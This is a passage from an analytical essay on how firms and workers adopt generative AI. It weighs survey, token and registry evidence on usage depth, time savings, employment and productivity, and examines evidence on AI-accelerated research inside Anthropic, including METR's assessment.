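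Output tokens rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025. The total therefore grew by about six times its June level. Existing customers contributed nearly three of those six, or about half of the growth, and new customers contributed the rest.

The fourfold rise took nine months, which is hard to call slow. It can't come from new customers, who explain much of the growth in other measures. The study also gives no sign that agents caused it. The total includes tokens from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but ChatGPT and similar non-agentic tools produced the overwhelming majority. That fits the British survey of early 2025, in which only 7% of the businesses that used AI, or about 1% of all businesses, had adopted agentic AI.

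Use also accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, whether they had adopted the product recently or two years earlier. If growth came mainly from each firm's gradual learning, use should accelerate at different times in firms that started at different times. A simultaneous acceleration suggests a common cause, such as a better model or a change to the product. This is some of the best evidence in the firm data that use responds quickly to what AI companies release, as the economy-wide version of the pace-first view predicts. The evidence is weaker because it measures use in tokens, and a new model that writes longer answers would also raise every customer's total at the same time.

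ChatGPT Enterprise customers aren't typical firms. Among US public companies in the study, the median customer had 2,934 employees and revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, while the median company without it had 424 employees and revenue of $210 million. Customers had also built up more intangible capital, such as research and organisational know-how, by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that generative AI depends on capabilities a firm already has. If so, firms that haven't adopted it can't catch up just by buying it. The comparison doesn't prove this, because companies with a lot of intangible capital also tend to employ more people whose jobs involve writing and analysis, and those people would find a chatbot useful anyway.

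### How tokens can multiply while procedures stay the same

The number of tokens is the number of people using the chatbot, times the messages each person sends, times the average length of the replies. At a hypothetical insurer, 100 employees each send 20 messages a week and receive replies of 300 tokens, for a total of 600,000 tokens a week. Nine months later, 150 employees each send 32 messages a week and the replies average 500 tokens, for a total of 2.4 million.

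The insurer's total has quadrupled, as it did for OpenAI's existing customers, but no single part of it has doubled. A claim may still pass through the same departments in the same order and need the same signatures. Employees write their letters faster and perhaps better, but the customer waits just as long as before if the next person in the chain still looks at claims only on Thursdays.

A firm can also reorganise without generating many output tokens. Suppose the insurer has a model read each of its 10,000 weekly claims and reply with a label of about five tokens, "pay", "check" or "refuse", and then pays the first group without further review. The model produces 50,000 tokens a week, a twelfth of what the chatbot users produced at the start. Yet the insurer has changed who makes the decision, how long most customers wait and what its claims staff do. This is full integration, but it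 would barely show in a chart of output tokens.

Use of ChatGPT Enterprise looks more like the first case. More than half of its active users write documents or technical text with it in a given week, and nearly half use it for technical digital work. Workers in finance are more likely than others to try it for financial and tax tasks. But industries differ much less by volume of messages, and writing, technical work and communication make up a large share in all of them. If firms had built the chatbot into their core procedures, an insurer's messages would probably look quite different from a manufacturer's.

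At these firms, early-career workers and trainees send about eight or nine more messages a week than their firm's average active user, while managers and executives send fewer. Junior staff can change how they do their own tasks, but they rarely have the authority to change how departments work together. Their heavier use is therefore a reason to expect output to change before procedures do.

The ChatGPT Enterprise data leave out use through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets a company connect a model directly to its own software. The insurer in the second example would probably use that interface. The data can show that employees use a chatbot more and more, but they would miss much of the integration even if it were happening, so they are weak evidence that firms aren't integrating AI.

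### Where "slow and shallow" fits

The common description of firms' AI adoption as "slow and shallow" combines two claims that need separate tests. "Slow" poorly describes how widely AI has spread among firms. American use grew by about 40% in under a year with the survey question unchanged, British use nearly tripled in less than three years, and firms in both countries adopted AI faster than they had said they would. "Slow" also doesn't fit the intensity of use at OpenAI's corporate customers.

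"Shallow" fits much better, and it isn't only true of small firms. Large firms are more likely to use AI, but in the ONS survey those that do are *less* likely to use it extensively:

| Employees | Firms using AI | Users who use it extensively | Extensive users as a share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 28% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 250 or more | 49% | 9% | 4.4% |

In these figures, extensive use is about equally rare among the smallest and largest British businesses. The comparison is rough, because large firms were much more often unsure of the answer and a firm with a handful of staff can more easily meet the description "extensively" than one with thousands. Still, it is a reason not to rely on surveys that lean towards large companies, such as McKinsey's, as a guide to how AI integration will proceed.

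Differences between business functions probably matter more than differences between firm sizes. Among firms that use AI, it has become an ordinary tool in marketing, administration and IT, but is still uncommon in production, distribution and sourcing. If AI wrote most advertisements but had no part in most deliveries, a single average for the whole firm would hide how much further adoption had gone in marketing than in distribution.

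These results count against the economy-wide version, which predicts that firms in most industries will integrate AI within a year or two of capable models. They do much less to show whether the lag will be decades or a few years, because integration would be rare at first in either case. The trend in extensive use would help more than its current level, but the ONS has asked about extensive use only once. If the share of AI-using firms that say "extensively" stays near 10%, extensive use will grow only as fast as the number of AI-using firms, and it will be uncommon even when nearly every firm uses AI. If that share doubles within a year or two while more firms start using AI, lags of decades will start to look too long.

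## Measuring how much work AI does and what has changed as a result

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, and so does someone who works with it all day. To find out how much work AI does, we have to count hours instead of users. The Real-Time Population Survey asks American workers how long they use generative AI for their jobs and how much time it saves them. Its estimates for the second quarter of 2026 shrink quickly on the way from use to time saved:

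| Step | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Uses generative AI for any purpose | 61.8% | Adults aged 18–64 |
| Uses it for work | 45.2% | Employed adults aged 18–64 |
| Used it for work last week | 39.2% | Employed adults aged 18–64 |
| Work hours assisted | 6.3% | All work hours |
| Time savings | 2.2% | All work hours |

The last three figures appear in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Dividing them by one another gives rough estimates for the average user. If the people who used AI last week worked 40 hours, they used AI for about 6.4 of those hours and saved about 2.2 hours. An hour of work with AI therefore replaces about an hour and 21 minutes of work without it.

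Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which relies on the low share of work hours that involve generative AI, needs updating. They cited a range of 0.5 to 3.5% for August 2024, but the survey's figure for the following months was already 4.1%, and it has since risen by half. Their broader point still holds, since workers don't knowingly use generative AI in about 94% of work hours.

### How answers in brackets become percentages

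The estimates of time savings rely on workers' own reports, since nobody timed them with and without AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) asked all respondents who had used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to complete the same work without it. Respondents chose a bracket, from less than one hour to more than four. Calculating the share of work hours saved then requires converting each bracket into a number, adding up the hours with non-users counted as zero, and dividing by all hours worked.

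In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, 39 used AI last week. Ten of them say it saved less than an hour, ten say one to two hours, nine say two to three, four say three to four and six say more than four. If we count each closed range at its midpoint and the open one as five hours, the group saved 86.5 of its 4,000 hours, or 2.2%. If the last six saved eight hours each, the figure is 2.6%. The estimate is least reliable for those six, because "more than four hours" could mean five or thirty.

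Workers can also overstate how much time AI saves them. They may forget the time they spent writing prompts and correcting the results, and few people know how long a task would have taken without AI. Someone who has a chatbot write a 20-page background paper might report several hours saved, even if they would never have written it themselves.

Other errors make the figures too low. Workers don't always recognise AI inside other software, so the survey's economists treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. Better work that takes just as long doesn't count as time saved. Work hours assisted include only the time a worker spends actively using AI, so an agent that works alone for an afternoon after a two-minute instruction adds only two minutes. This matters little while few people use agents, but it could soon make the measure misleading in occupations where many do.

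Separate surveys suggest that the estimates are roughly the right size. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American employees in December 2025, who reported using AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. CBS News reported that in the Census Bureau's household survey, about a third of workers who use AI said it cut the time they spent on assignments by one to two hours. If they meant per week, that is close to the 2.2 hours above. So AI probably assists around a twentieth of American work hours, and the share is very unlikely to be as high as a fifth or as low as a hundredth.

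### More hours with AI, but no more time saved in each

Time savings rose from 1.41% of work hours in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 2.17% in the second quarter of 2026. That is a 54% increase, averaging about half a percentage point a year. Savings barely changed in the final quarter, though a single quarter means little in a survey of this size. The economy-wide version of the pace-first view predicts steep rises after large gains in capability, but savings did not rise steeply in any quarter.

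The share of work hours assisted by AI grew from 4.1% to 6.3%, about the same proportional increase as in time savings, so the time saved in each hour of AI use hardly changed. It was about 21 minutes in the spring of 2026, compared with 21 minutes at the start if the 4.1% belongs to the last quarter of 2024, or 24 if it belongs to the first quarter of 2025. FRED Blog pairs the 4.1% with time savings of 1.6%, the series' value for early 2025.

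This result counts against the view that better models make each hour of use more valuable, because models improved a lot over this period. A pace-first writer could reply that people began with the uses where AI helps most, so later uses would pull the average down even if AI got much better at the original ones. That could well be true, and the open bracket may hide some very large savings. But if a typical user's savings had doubled from two hours to four, the survey would probably have shown it.

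The average user didn't spend much more time with AI either. The share of workers who used it in the previous week rose from 28.2% in August 2024 to 39.2%, which accounts for most of the growth in hours. FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using AI more, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a paper based on the same survey, finds that weekly hours per work user stayed flat. As with British firms, the average can stay flat even if early adopters use AI more. By contrast, output tokens at OpenAI's corporate customers nearly quadrupled, though token counts can rise without anyone spending more time using AI.

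If the growth in hours has come from more people using AI, the fall of about a tenth in work use in August 2026 matters more. If the remaining users saved as much time on average as users did in the spring, time savings would fall to about 1.9%. They would fall less if most of those who stopped were light users.

### Which tasks people do with AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, examines AI use in the individual tasks of workers' jobs. It pools responses from nearly 14,000 workers across four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026. Each respondent named their occupation and saw its ten most important tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. They selected the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and then those that generative AI regularly helped with. A task's adoption rate is the share of people performing it who use AI for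 it.

The highest adoption rate for any task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3% of tasks are above 50%. Preparing research reports and analysing data have rates almost as high, while nobody in the sample used AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. Occupations reach higher rates than tasks, with about one in six above 70%, because using AI for one task is enough to make someone a user. If 40% of the people in an occupation use AI for each of five tasks, anywhere from 40% to 100% of them use it for at least one, depending on how much the groups overlap.

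Even these rates probably overstate how much of the work AI does. For example, a lawyer who regularly has AI summarise one document in twenty counts as using it for reading documents.

The paper includes a simple formula for AI's effect on productivity across the economy. It multiplies each task's share of all work by the share of workers who use AI for it and by how much more productive those workers become, then adds up the results. A task that makes up 5% of work, with 40% adoption and a 30% gain for users, adds 0.6%. Doubling the adoption rate would double that, as would a model that doubled the users' gain. On the economy-wide version of the pace-first view, a better model should quickly raise both adoption and users' gains, whereas on the diffusion-first view, adoption follows its own, slower timetable.

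The data give the diffusion-first view some support. For most tasks, more than half of the people who do the work don't use AI for it, although they all have access to much the same chatbots. The task explains only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44%, but age, sex, race and education account for very little of the differences between workers. Skills, habits, beliefs and employers are more likely causes.

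Bick and his coauthors think learning is part of the answer. Workers who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. They also estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in how commonly people use AI for a worker's other tasks raises that worker's chance of using it for a given task by five to seven points. This could still reflect the kind of person who ends up with those tasks, since the estimate compares workers only within broad occupational groups. If the learning is real, use will deepen for years even without better models, which fits lags of a few years better than lags of decades.

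Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists gave the Federal Reserve's chair a similar message, that AI use is "wide but shallow". The task data support the claim that use is shallow. They are weaker evidence that firms set the pace, because the survey can't separate a worker's own reluctance from an employer's rules.

### Predicted use, reported use and chat logs

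Before anyone had good data on use, economists relied on exposure scores, which predict which tasks and jobs AI can affect. One widely used set counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity in it. Depending on the score, exposure explains 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption between occupations and 7% to 44% of the variation between tasks. The scores are much worse at predicting which individuals use AI. The two that the paper tests on individual workers each explain less than 9% of the variation.

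The exposure scores are furthest off where they overpredict AI use by clerical workers and underpredict it by chief executives. They predict that 54% of receptionists and 61% of customer service representatives use AI, but only 8% and 30% do. Among chief executives, 80% use it, compared with a predicted 52%. Bick and his coauthors suggest that clerical workers face rules about confidential data and have little reason to experiment, while people with more autonomy can start using AI on their own. The scores may also overrate what a chatbot can do at a front desk. Either way, a forecast that assumes AI is about to transform exposed jobs leaves out the delays that the diffusion-first view emphasizes.

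Chat logs, which might seem to avoid these problems, differ greatly from the survey. Bick and his coauthors compared how AI use was divided among 332 kinds of task in each source. The survey's correlation with the logs was 0.11 for OpenAI, 0.34 for Anthropic and 0.10 for Microsoft, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correlations between the companies' logs were little higher, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

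Much of the trouble comes from missing context. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse some data, the work would come under researching a topic in one's field in O\*NET. A classifier given only the conversation will probably label it as analysing data, a task O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, over 15% of OpenAI's chats are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations that officially include that task. Researchers who use these labels to work out which occupations use AI will attribute the work of lawyers, managers and scientists to editors.

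Classification can't fully explain why the sources differ, because they still differ when the tasks are grouped into nine broad categories. Use in the logs is also measured in messages, so a task that takes 40 messages weighs more than one that takes a single prompt. The survey covers only each occupation's ten main tasks.

### What executives see in their own firms

Workers can report the time they saved, but managers are better placed to know whether the firm produces more. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The March 2026 revision reports that 69% of the firms use some kind of AI, but only 41% use language models to generate text.

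The executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. This figure also comes from brackets. 28% don't use AI, 41% use it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for more than five. Using midpoints for the closed brackets gives an average of 1.5 only if the top group averages about eight hours. If that group averaged 15 hours, the overall average would be nearly two. The upward trend is clearer than the exact level. British executives went from 0.9 hours to 1.4 in less than a year, and the share who didn't use AI fell from 45% to 25%.

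About nine in ten executives surveyed said AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The average reported effect across all firms was almost exactly zero for employment and a 0.29% gain for productivity, which the survey defines as sales per employee.

They expect more from the next three years:

| Expected effect over three years | Productivity | Employment |
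|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Even the American executives expect a productivity gain of less than 1% a year, and 60% of all the executives expect no effect. But the survey could hardly have recorded a forecast of transformation, because its highest category is a change of more than 5%, which Yotzov and his coauthors count as 7.5%. An executive who expected output per worker to double would be counted the same as one who expected a 6% gain. The averages are therefore more informative about how many executives expect large effects than about how large those effects would be. Only 12% expect a productivity gain above 5%.

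The executives' predictions of sales and employment a year ahead have closely matched the outcomes. That is some reason to trust their forecasts about AI, but the earlier predictions covered a shorter period and things they had seen many times before. Executives in Britain were also still revising their views of AI quite quickly. During 2025, the productivity gain they expected rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the job loss they expected rose from 0.8% to 1.4%.

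### Jobs in the Census survey and the Danish registers

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the answers:

| Effect on employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

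These are percentages of firms that use AI. Adoption more than tripled between the two rounds, partly because the wording changed, but the share of users reporting any effect fell slightly. Weighting firms by employment hardly changes the results, so the unweighted average isn't missing big losses at large firms.

But managers may not count a job they never created as a loss. Two Danish studies link surveys of AI use to official records of employment and pay instead of relying on managers' impressions, and they reach different conclusions.

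Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations where AI should matter most, such as software developers, journalists and office clerks, and compared how adopters and similar non-adopters fared before and after chatbots arrived. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%. The March 2026 update rules out effects larger than 2%, two years after ChatGPT's release. Neither daily users nor people who reported large productivity gains earned measurably more than comparable workers.

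The update did find that chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and that those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' did. There were too few of them to change the overall averages, and ambitious people may simply be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

Denmark's central bank found a larger effect on employment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with each firm's 2021–2022 trend. Relative to firms that didn't use AI, employment at the adopters was 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. All of the gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, where employment was about 15% below trend. They hired fewer people rather than dismissing staff, and the drop was steepest in the occupations most exposed to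 AI.

A firm's employment can be 15% below trend without having fallen. A firm that had 50 workers at the end of 2022 and kept growing by 6% a year would have had about 60 three years later. If it is 15% below that, it has about 51 workers, and its manager could truthfully tell a statistics office that AI hadn't reduced the workforce.

Timing explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies, because the central bank's gap was already around 6% in December 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop. The studies also define adopters differently. Humlum and Vestergaard classify workplaces by whether employers encouraged chatbots, while the central bank classifies firms by whether they used any AI by 2023. A more worrying possibility is that the early adopters had been growing unusually fast and would have slowed anyway. The trend runs to late 2025 but is based on only two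 years of growth. Bonin and his coauthors don't claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and hire less as part of the same plan.

Neither study finds that AI has reduced employment in Denmark as a whole. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes central bank governor Signe Krogstrup as saying that the expected transformation "has begun". But she also thought the workers these firms didn't hire had found jobs elsewhere.

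Both studies also give reason not to blame AI whenever employment falls in an exposed occupation. In the United States, researchers at Stanford estimated that generative AI had cut the relative employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16%. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but firms that had adopted chatbots weren't causing it. In the central bank's data, AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the tendency for employment to fall more in exposed industries.

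In American data, AI's effects on jobs seem to depend more on how far firms integrate it than on workers' use of it. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that deployed AI in more business functions and invested more in it tended to report falling employment. Once the researchers controlled for this, workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with falling employment. If this holds up, today's small effects are weak evidence of what will happen when more firms reorganise.

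### Why saved time may not become output

In late 2025, American workers said AI saved 2.0% of all work hours. American executives reported a productivity gain of less than 0.3% over three years. The samples differ, but if both figures are accurate, about an eighth of the saved time had turned into extra sales per employee.

Some of the missing time goes into checking AI's work. In a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work. Among those who didn't, the most common reason was extra time spent on review, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026). If workers leave out review time when they estimate their savings, the 2% estimate is too high.

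Most of the rest probably stays inside the job. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks. Those tasks may be valuable, but they don't necessarily bring in money. A marketing department that finishes its advertisements by Wednesday can make more on Thursday, but the firm's sales will rise only if customers respond. AI also creates work. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks because of it, such as reviewing its output or writing policies for its use.

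Faster individuals also don't make a firm faster if the next step in the process takes as long as before, and few firms have changed their processes. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the AI-using firms in the Census supplement had changed nothing about their business to use it. Only 15% had built new workflows, a low share that diffusion-first writers would expect.

Gains may also take time to appear in the accounts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found a "productivity paradox", which they attribute mainly to a delay before the benefits show up as revenue. Unlike with earlier technologies, the typical firm has invested little in new equipment and mostly rents its AI. Renting makes AI cheap to start using, but also easy to give up if the benefits don't come. In Denmark's official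 survey, about half of the firms that had adopted AI said it wasn't yet profitable.

### Productivity and prices across the economy

If all the time workers save became output, AI would be adding about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, because time savings have been growing by about that much annually. Forecasts fall on both sides of this figure. Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, while economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 points every year. The comparison with Acemoglu is approximate because his figure is for total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital. If all saved time became output, workers' reports would already make his forecast look too low, but if only an eighth does, AI adds less than a tenth of a point a year.

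Official statistics can't settle which is closer. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. Their review for the Federal Reserve, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, concludes that AI's effects on productivity and the labour market appear small so far. Companies are talking about AI more often when they explain their productivity to investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but no clear effect has appeared in the aggregate data.

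Comparing industries is a more promising test, because the gains should appear first where workers save the most time. Bick and colleagues track time savings by industry and, in their 2025 update, looked for effects on the wider economy. If workers save 4% of their hours in one industry and 1% in another, time savings can explain a productivity gap of about three percentage points between them. A much wider gap would suggest another cause, such as the rapid growth already under way in software and finance, or a benefit of AI that workers don't experience as saved time.

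European data have the same difficulty. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for an association of chambers of commerce, found that labour productivity was higher where more firms used AI. The link was strongest for image recognition and process automation, so it isn't mainly evidence about chatbots. More productive firms are also more likely to adopt AI, as Yotzov and his coauthors found in Britain and America.

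So far, spending on building AI has affected the American economy more clearly than workers' use of it has. Carollo and colleagues find that building data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. Businesses that don't use AI may therefore already be paying more for computers.

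## Finding out why deep use came first in software

Software is the main exception to the pattern of wide but shallow use. AI writes most of the code at one leading AI company, while most firms that use AI do so to help employees write and search. The two explanations for this difference lead to different forecasts.

The capability explanation is that models became good enough at programming before they became good enough at other work. On this view, AI would still get too many of an insurer's claims wrong, so the insurer hasn't handed them over. Once a model can handle claims, insurers will use it, much as software companies did for code. The organisational explanation is that existing models could already do much more of the insurer's work than they do, but someone has to find the uses, connect the model to the firm's records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model would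 help little with those tasks.

If the capability explanation is right, the data on firms are consistent with the economy-wide version of the pace-first view. Use would be shallow only because models weren't good enough yet, and deep use should follow soon after they are. If the organisational explanation is right, better models will mostly widen the gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it, as the diffusion-first view predicts. Evidence from inside AI companies directly tests the laboratory version of the pace-first view.

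Both explanations can be partly true, and it isn't always obvious which one accounts for a given obstacle. A model that gets one insurance claim in twenty wrong is useless to an insurer that can't tell which claims are wrong, but it may be very useful to one that can easily catch the errors.

### How much of its own work Anthropic gives to Claude

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic had a large financial interest in them. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion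 in all. The figures also advertise the coding agent that Anthropic sells.

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the numbers are probably accurate. But the amount of code is a poor measure of how much useful work gets done. AI can write long programs where short ones would do, and engineers who can get a program in five minutes will ask for many they would never have bothered to write by hand.

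Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is more relevant to the laboratory version. The company published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude investigated how people and AI had divided the work, and a separate Claude model graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led by AI" means Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

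By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI. An obvious weakness is that the company's own model graded its own importance. A constant bias would affect the level more than the trend, but the trend is also a problem because the figure counts only work above a threshold. A modest improvement in many tasks just below that threshold would look like a sudden jump.

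Whether all this use made the models improve faster is a separate question, which the outside evaluator METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

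The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. An acceleration is therefore likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

METR's staff guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's progress doubled, it would have been only 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That equals about 2.3 on the scale of the "AI 2027" multiplier, which covers only algorithms. The scenario has this multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Starting from METR's 1.3 or 3 instead of 2 gives about 1.5 or 3.3 on the same scale, so the estimate fits the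 scenario's schedule but also fits a noticeably slower one.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens from the company and depends on companies for this kind of access. A bigger problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. As a result, outsiders can't check how METR got from the evidence to its estimate.

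Anthropic doesn't always gain from reporting a high number, because a large speed-up impresses investors but also brings the company closer to the limits in its own safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company called a speed-up above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of July 2026 may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's estimates are therefore more likely to be too high in statements to investors and too low in statements about risk.

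A 45-fold increase in code with only a twofold increase in progress is what we should expect if writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding once took half of a project's time and now goes 45 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes 51% of its former time, so it goes about twice as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks therefore applies inside AI companies too, unless AI also takes over the rest of the work, such as choosing experiments.

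### Programmers at ordinary companies

Programmers outside AI companies do similar work and can buy much the same models, but there is less evidence that they use them deeply. In McKinsey's survey from the summer of 2025, 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an AI agent somewhere in the business. No more than 10% said so for any single function, including software engineering. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains from showing that agents matter and that most companies still need help with them.

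The survey is too old to show the effect of later coding agents. OpenAI's corporate records are more recent, but Chatterji and colleagues found that they contain little output from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers at some customers no doubt used rival agents, or reached OpenAI's models in ways these records don't cover.

If the difference is real, it supports the organisational explanation even within software. An AI company's engineers know what the models can do, don't need approval from a cautious purchasing department and can ask the people who built a tool to change it. They can also use new models before anyone else, but that advantage in capability lasts only until the models go on sale.

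### Sectors and countries with the same models

A gap in AI use between industries doesn't necessarily separate the explanations, even though firms in every industry can buy the same models. ONS found in June 2026 that 58% of British businesses in information and communication used AI, compared with 13% in construction. Both explanations predict this gap, because language models can't do the physical work that construction requires.

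Comparing different kinds of office work is fairer. In the British government's survey of early 2025, cited in Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), 43% of information and communication businesses used AI, compared with 23% in business services and 21% in finance and real estate, where many people also spend their days reading and writing. The fact that models were better at code than at accounts can't easily explain the gap, because businesses mostly used AI for marketing, administration and IT, which every industry does some of.

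Private education is among the heaviest users in the ONS data, alongside information and communication. A school can't test a lesson plan automatically the way a programmer tests code, so how widely an industry uses AI seems to depend more on how much of its work is text than on how easily someone can check that work, though this may not be true of deep use.

The capability explanation accounts less well for differences between countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. People in occupations that AI can help with were much more likely to use generative AI, as the capability explanation predicts. Across Europe, 12% of workers used it for their job, but national rates ranged from under 3% to about 25%.

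The link between what AI could do for an occupation and whether people used it was stronger among workers with degrees, in jobs with more abstract tasks and where employees had a say in workplace decisions. It was also stronger in countries where more people used computers regularly and employers provided more training. Giving employees a say in decisions doesn't make a chatbot more capable, so something other than the model must also affect whether people use it.

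Language could explain part of the difference between countries, because the models of 2024 worked better in English than in many smaller languages. Education may also be a proxy for differences between jobs with the same title. But other research supports a similar conclusion. Henseke reports that Bick and his coauthors attribute most of the gap between Europe and the United States to the makeup of the workforce, the mix of firms and how much employers encourage AI use. Henseke gives more weight to workers' skills, but none of these causes is a limit on the models.

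Differences between firms also suggest that management matters. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms, and ONS reports that British firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt advanced technologies. Younger firms have fewer old procedures to change, but they may also have more programmers, so their higher AI use doesn't prove that procedures are the obstacle.

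### Coworkers who do the same tasks

Comparing people who do the same task removes most differences in what AI could do for them. In the American survey that asked about individual tasks, most people doing a typical task didn't use AI for it, even when others did.

The Danish research goes further by comparing coworkers. Henseke reports that Humlum and Vestergaard found women in 11 exposed occupations 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used generative AI for work. The gap persisted between coworkers with the same mix of tasks. They had the same employer and could use the same models, so the models' capabilities and the firm's procedures can't easily explain the gap.

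Non-users' reasons are more informative. They most often cited a need for training, and employers' restrictions were another leading barrier. Women were more likely than men to mention training and less likely to mention restrictions. A firm can lift a restriction in a day and teach someone to use a chatbot in a few weeks, so neither obstacle has to last for decades. Redesigning a claims department takes longer, but these workers were only explaining why they didn't use AI themselves.

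This is good evidence that people underuse existing models, but it doesn't rule out that better ones would help. Some people get poor results from a chatbot because they don't know how to describe what they want. A model that could work from a vague request, or ask the right questions first, might help them more than a training course.

### Adoption after the stronger models of late 2025

If capability is the main obstacle, deep use should have spread after AI companies released much stronger coding and agent models in late 2025 and 2026, as it did in software. In early 2025, experienced developers in METR's randomised trial worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. By September 2026, Claude was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code, and the share of research it led had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Engineers also got better at using the tools, but practice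 alone seems unlikely to explain such a large change in so little time.

Outside software, the best test is an agent that doesn't require its users to write code. Anthropic released one, Claude Cowork, as a preview in January 2026. It can read files, operate other programs and carry out multi-step tasks. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports from the company's prospectus that early adoption of Cowork was faster than adoption of Claude Code at the same point after its release. That suggests considerable demand among office workers, though Anthropic was also much better known in January 2026 than when it released Claude Code eleven months earlier.

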